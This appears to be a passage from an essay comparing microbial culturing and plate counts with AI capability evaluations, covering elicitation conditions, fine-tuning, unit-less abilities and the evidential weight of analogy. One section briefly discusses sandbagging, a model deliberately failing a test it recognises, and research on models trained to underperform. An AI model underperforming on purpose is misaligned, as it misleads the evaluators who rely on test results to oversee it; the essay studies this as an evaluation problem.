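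Peroxide and answer formats both affect some subjects far more than others. *E. coli* grew at peroxide levels that stopped most pond bacteria. Similarly, a JSON layout that lowered Claude Haiku 4.5's score by about 36 points barely affected Claude Sonnet 4.6's. However, AI tests are easier to check than plates in one respect. Peroxide can kill a cell, and nobody can test a dead cell again, but a wrong answer leaves the model unchanged, so an evaluator can ask the same question in another format.

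Broken benchmark tasks partly resemble dead cells in a plate count. Dead cells cannot form colonies and broken tasks cannot be solved fairly, so both make the apparent shortfall larger. But broken tasks are a fault in the test, whereas dead cells are part of the sample.

The same formula can describe processes with different causes. The expression $1 - (1-p)^n$, where $p$ is the chance of the event on each day, attempt or throw, gives the chance that a dormant cell wakes within $n$ days, that a model succeeds at least once in $n$ independent attempts, and that a die shows at least one six in $n$ throws. Philosophers call this a formal analogy. Evaluators can use the same arithmetic for models, but the shared formula does not show that anything in a model resembles dormancy.

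Other causes of failure apply only to microbes or only to models. Microbes on a plate compete with one another, but evaluators normally run each task separately, so an easy task does not use up the tokens meant for a hard one. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024) lists refusals caused by safety training as one reason tests can fail to reveal everything a model can do, and microbes have no equivalent of that training.

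### Abilities have no natural unit

A figure such as "99% of cells do not grow" makes sense because a cell is a unit, and two people who count the same sample under a microscope should get roughly the same number. Abilities have no such unit, so their number depends on how someone divides them. A model that can do arithmetic but cannot write proofs has one of two abilities. If someone divides arithmetic into 20 skills by operation and length of number, the same model has 20 of 21.

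The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the same problem in a proposal by the nineteenth-century philosopher John Stuart Mill. Mill reasoned that if two things share nine of their ten known properties, any further property of one has a 90% chance of belonging to the other. But that percentage depends on how someone chooses to divide up the properties, so it has no firm meaning.

Evaluators can count what a model knows or can do within a defined category. Li and colleagues, for example, counted theorems and aimed to measure what a model "could potentially output" as well as what it did output. McFadyen and colleagues counted a benchmark task as within a model's reach if the model solved it in at least two of five attempts, a rule meant to exclude single lucky successes. But a count of theorems covers only one kind of knowledge, and a count of benchmark tasks depends on which tasks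 people wrote.

Percentages from the two fields can also look alike by accident. Raising the share of cells that grow from 0.5% to 25% removes about a quarter of the failures. On Humanity's Last Exam, repeated answers raised the average success rate from about 24% to about 42%, which removes 23% of the failures. The similarity is meaningless because the share of cells that fail depends partly on how many were dead, while the share of exam questions that models fail depends on how difficult the writers made them.

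Another advantage of counting cells is that it includes organisms nobody was looking for. Sequencing the DNA in a sample can then reveal what many of them are. In the American Society for Microbiology's *Bringing Microbial Dark Matter Into the Light*, Karen Lloyd describes organisms that biologists know about only because of DNA from the environment.

AI evaluators usually have to choose which abilities to test. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) gives the example of a language model also trained on genomic data. Such a model might recognise biological threats that people miss, but evaluators would test for this ability only if they had thought of it.

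### Training can create what it appears to reveal

When a colony appears on a new medium and the laboratory has ruled out stray microbes, its ancestor must have been in the sample, and the medium only allowed it to grow. Microbes do mutate in the laboratory, but mutation does not explain the many kinds of bacteria that appear on a new medium.

Prompts, token budgets and tools are like a microbe's growth medium in that they leave the model unchanged. Fine-tuning has no good counterpart among growing conditions. It can teach an ability as well as uncover one, so success after fine-tuning is weaker evidence of a hidden ability than a colony is of a hidden microbe.

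Some future systems may make the comparison even harder. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* argues that people should stop thinking of systems that learn new abilities on their own as having a "fixed capability profile". If such a system scored higher on a second test, an evaluator would have to ask whether the first test had missed an ability or the system had acquired one since.

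### A correct answer proves less than a colony

A visible colony shows that cells grew under the stated conditions. The main doubt is whether they came from the sample, so laboratories also incubate a plate with no sample on it. If colonies appear there too, stray microbes have contaminated the work.

A model's correct answer leaves more room for doubt than a microbe's growth on a plate. CeSIA's *Limitations*, part of a textbook from a French AI safety centre, states that evaluations can "definitively confirm" an ability but cannot conclusively prove its absence. The second claim is right, but the first is too strong if one success counts as confirmation. A model may have seen the answer in training, found it online or used a shortcut that fails on similar questions. *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)* argues more generally that benchmark results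 may overstate what models can do in the real world.

Like an empty plate, secret questions help rule out false positives, because a model cannot have memorised answers that nobody published. Evaluators can still make the opposite mistake and dismiss a real ability because it works in an unfamiliar way. In *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation*, Millière and Rathkopf (2026) call this "mechanistic chauvinism" and distinguish it from overlooking an obstacle that prevents a competent model from performing well. A model that uses a strange but general method can still multiply, while one that has memorised a table may fail on the next pair of numbers. Microbiologists do not face this problem with colonies, because a colony counts as growth even if the microbe's metabolism is unfamiliar.

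### Microbes cannot fail on purpose

Some dormant cells stay inactive even when they have food, which may help the population survive. A model that sandbags may be responding to the test itself, but these cells are not responding to being counted. Evaluators therefore can't use research on microbes to understand deliberate failure, and have to rely on experiments with models that researchers trained to underperform.

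### A missing microbe has grown somewhere

Every living cell in a sample descends from cells that divided, so conditions that allow its kind to grow must have existed somewhere. This supports Steen and colleagues' advice to call a microbe "uncultured" instead of "unculturable". Researchers who have failed for years to culture a microbe still know that it can grow in nature, even if they cannot reproduce the conditions.

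Microbiologists who see a living cell know that conditions in which it could grow once existed. Evaluators can't make the same inference when a model fails at a task, because the model may never have acquired the ability, in which case it would fail in every setting. This is probably the most important difference for the argument.

Even with this guarantee, some microbes do not grow after modest changes to culture conditions. Lloyd and colleagues give the example of *Nitrosopumilus*, the first cultured member of its phylum, which grew only after many months with extremely scarce nutrients. They expect other distant lineages to need new kinds of methods.

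Some models also keep failing when given more of the same help, as Claude Sonnet 4.5 did on the simulated company network. A different scaffold might have taken it further. More training might have too, but any success would then have come from a changed model.

### Does the comparison count as evidence?

The best case for treating the comparison as evidence is that evaluators often have to judge a test before anyone has repeated it under other conditions. Pietsch, in *A causal approach to analogy*, describes analogical reasoning as a way of combining evidence from different phenomena. On this view, the plate is one of many tests with fixed conditions, and its failure to detect many microbes is a reason to be cautious about the others.

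Ray observes in *Through the Looking Glass, and What Zheludev et al. (2024) Found There* that every new way of looking has shown microbiologists more than they expected. One recent find is the obelisk, a rod-shaped piece of RNA about 1,000 letters long, shorter than any viral genome. The same has happened outside microbiology. For example, infants who seemed to know nothing about gravity showed surprise at floating objects. An evaluator with no better information has some reason to expect that a new test will miss something too.

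Norton argues in *The Material Theory of Induction* that similarity itself provides little of the support for an inference by analogy. Galileo saw points of light on the dark part of the moon grow and join the advancing sunlight, and inferred that they were mountain peaks. The earth was a convenient example, but he could equally have thought of a person turning towards a lantern, whose nose lights up before the rest of the face. His inference rested on a fact about the moon, that straight rays of sunlight were casting shadows on it.

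Plates and AI tests also share a fact of this kind, since success requires both the ability and suitable conditions. If a share $T$ of the tasks is within a model's ability, and the conditions allow a fraction $d$ of those to succeed, the score without lucky or memorised answers is

$$S = T \times d$$

A score of 30% could mean that the model can do 30% of the tasks and the test detected them all, or that it can do 60% and the test detected half. This is true of any test, and we can see it without the comparison to microbes. Bartha (2020) agrees with Norton that no universal scheme separates good analogies from bad ones, but objects that Norton's approach gives little guidance when the shared fact is unclear. Here the shared fact is clear but weak, because it allows $d$ to be anything from 0 to 1.

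The best reason to treat the comparison only as a source of ideas is that evaluators can study AI tests directly. An evaluator who suspects that a token budget is too small can usually raise it and rerun the test. Physicists, by contrast, have built laboratory systems that imitate black holes partly because they cannot experiment on a real one, and philosophers disagree about whether the results count as evidence about black holes.

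Scientists also test well-established analogies by measurement. Norton's example is the Reynolds analogy, which engineers use to estimate how fast a fluid in a pipe loses heat by measuring friction, which is easier. Experiments showed that the rule works roughly for gases in turbulent flow but fails for liquids and for smooth flow. The comparison between incubation time and token budgets is similarly uneven. Larger token budgets brought large gains on FrontierMath and almost none on HealthBench, a difference that only measurement could have shown.

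People can also choose a comparison to suit the conclusion they want. According to the encyclopedia, advocates of an analogy tend to highlight the similarities, while critics stress the differences. Someone who wanted the opposite conclusion could start with Nim Chimpsky instead of microbes. Nim was a chimpanzee who did not learn grammar even when researchers used sign language to remove the obstacle of speech. His case suggests better conditions will confirm a failure. Both comparisons are fair, but neither shows how often AI tests miss an ability.

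Comparing plates with AI tests adds no new observation for someone who already knows the facts about both. Some philosophers therefore give analogy the smaller role of helping to set the starting probability of an untested idea. Suppose an evaluator thinks there is a 10% chance that a test hides a large ability, but the history of plate counts would justify 20%. The evaluator then reruns the test under better conditions, and the score jumps. A jump of that size is ten times as likely if the first test was hiding an ability as if it was not.

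| Evidence | Starting from 10% | Starting from 20% |
|---|---|---|
| One jump in score | 53% | 71% |
| Two independent jumps | 92% | 96% |
| One flat result, ten times as likely if nothing was hidden | 1% | 2% |

The comparison adds a little evidence about a test that nobody has repeated, but almost none about one that evaluators have studied thoroughly, because direct evidence soon matters far more. Benjamin Franklin used an analogy in this way in 1749. He listed twelve similarities between lightning and laboratory electricity, thought that metal points would probably attract lightning too, and called for an experiment to test it.
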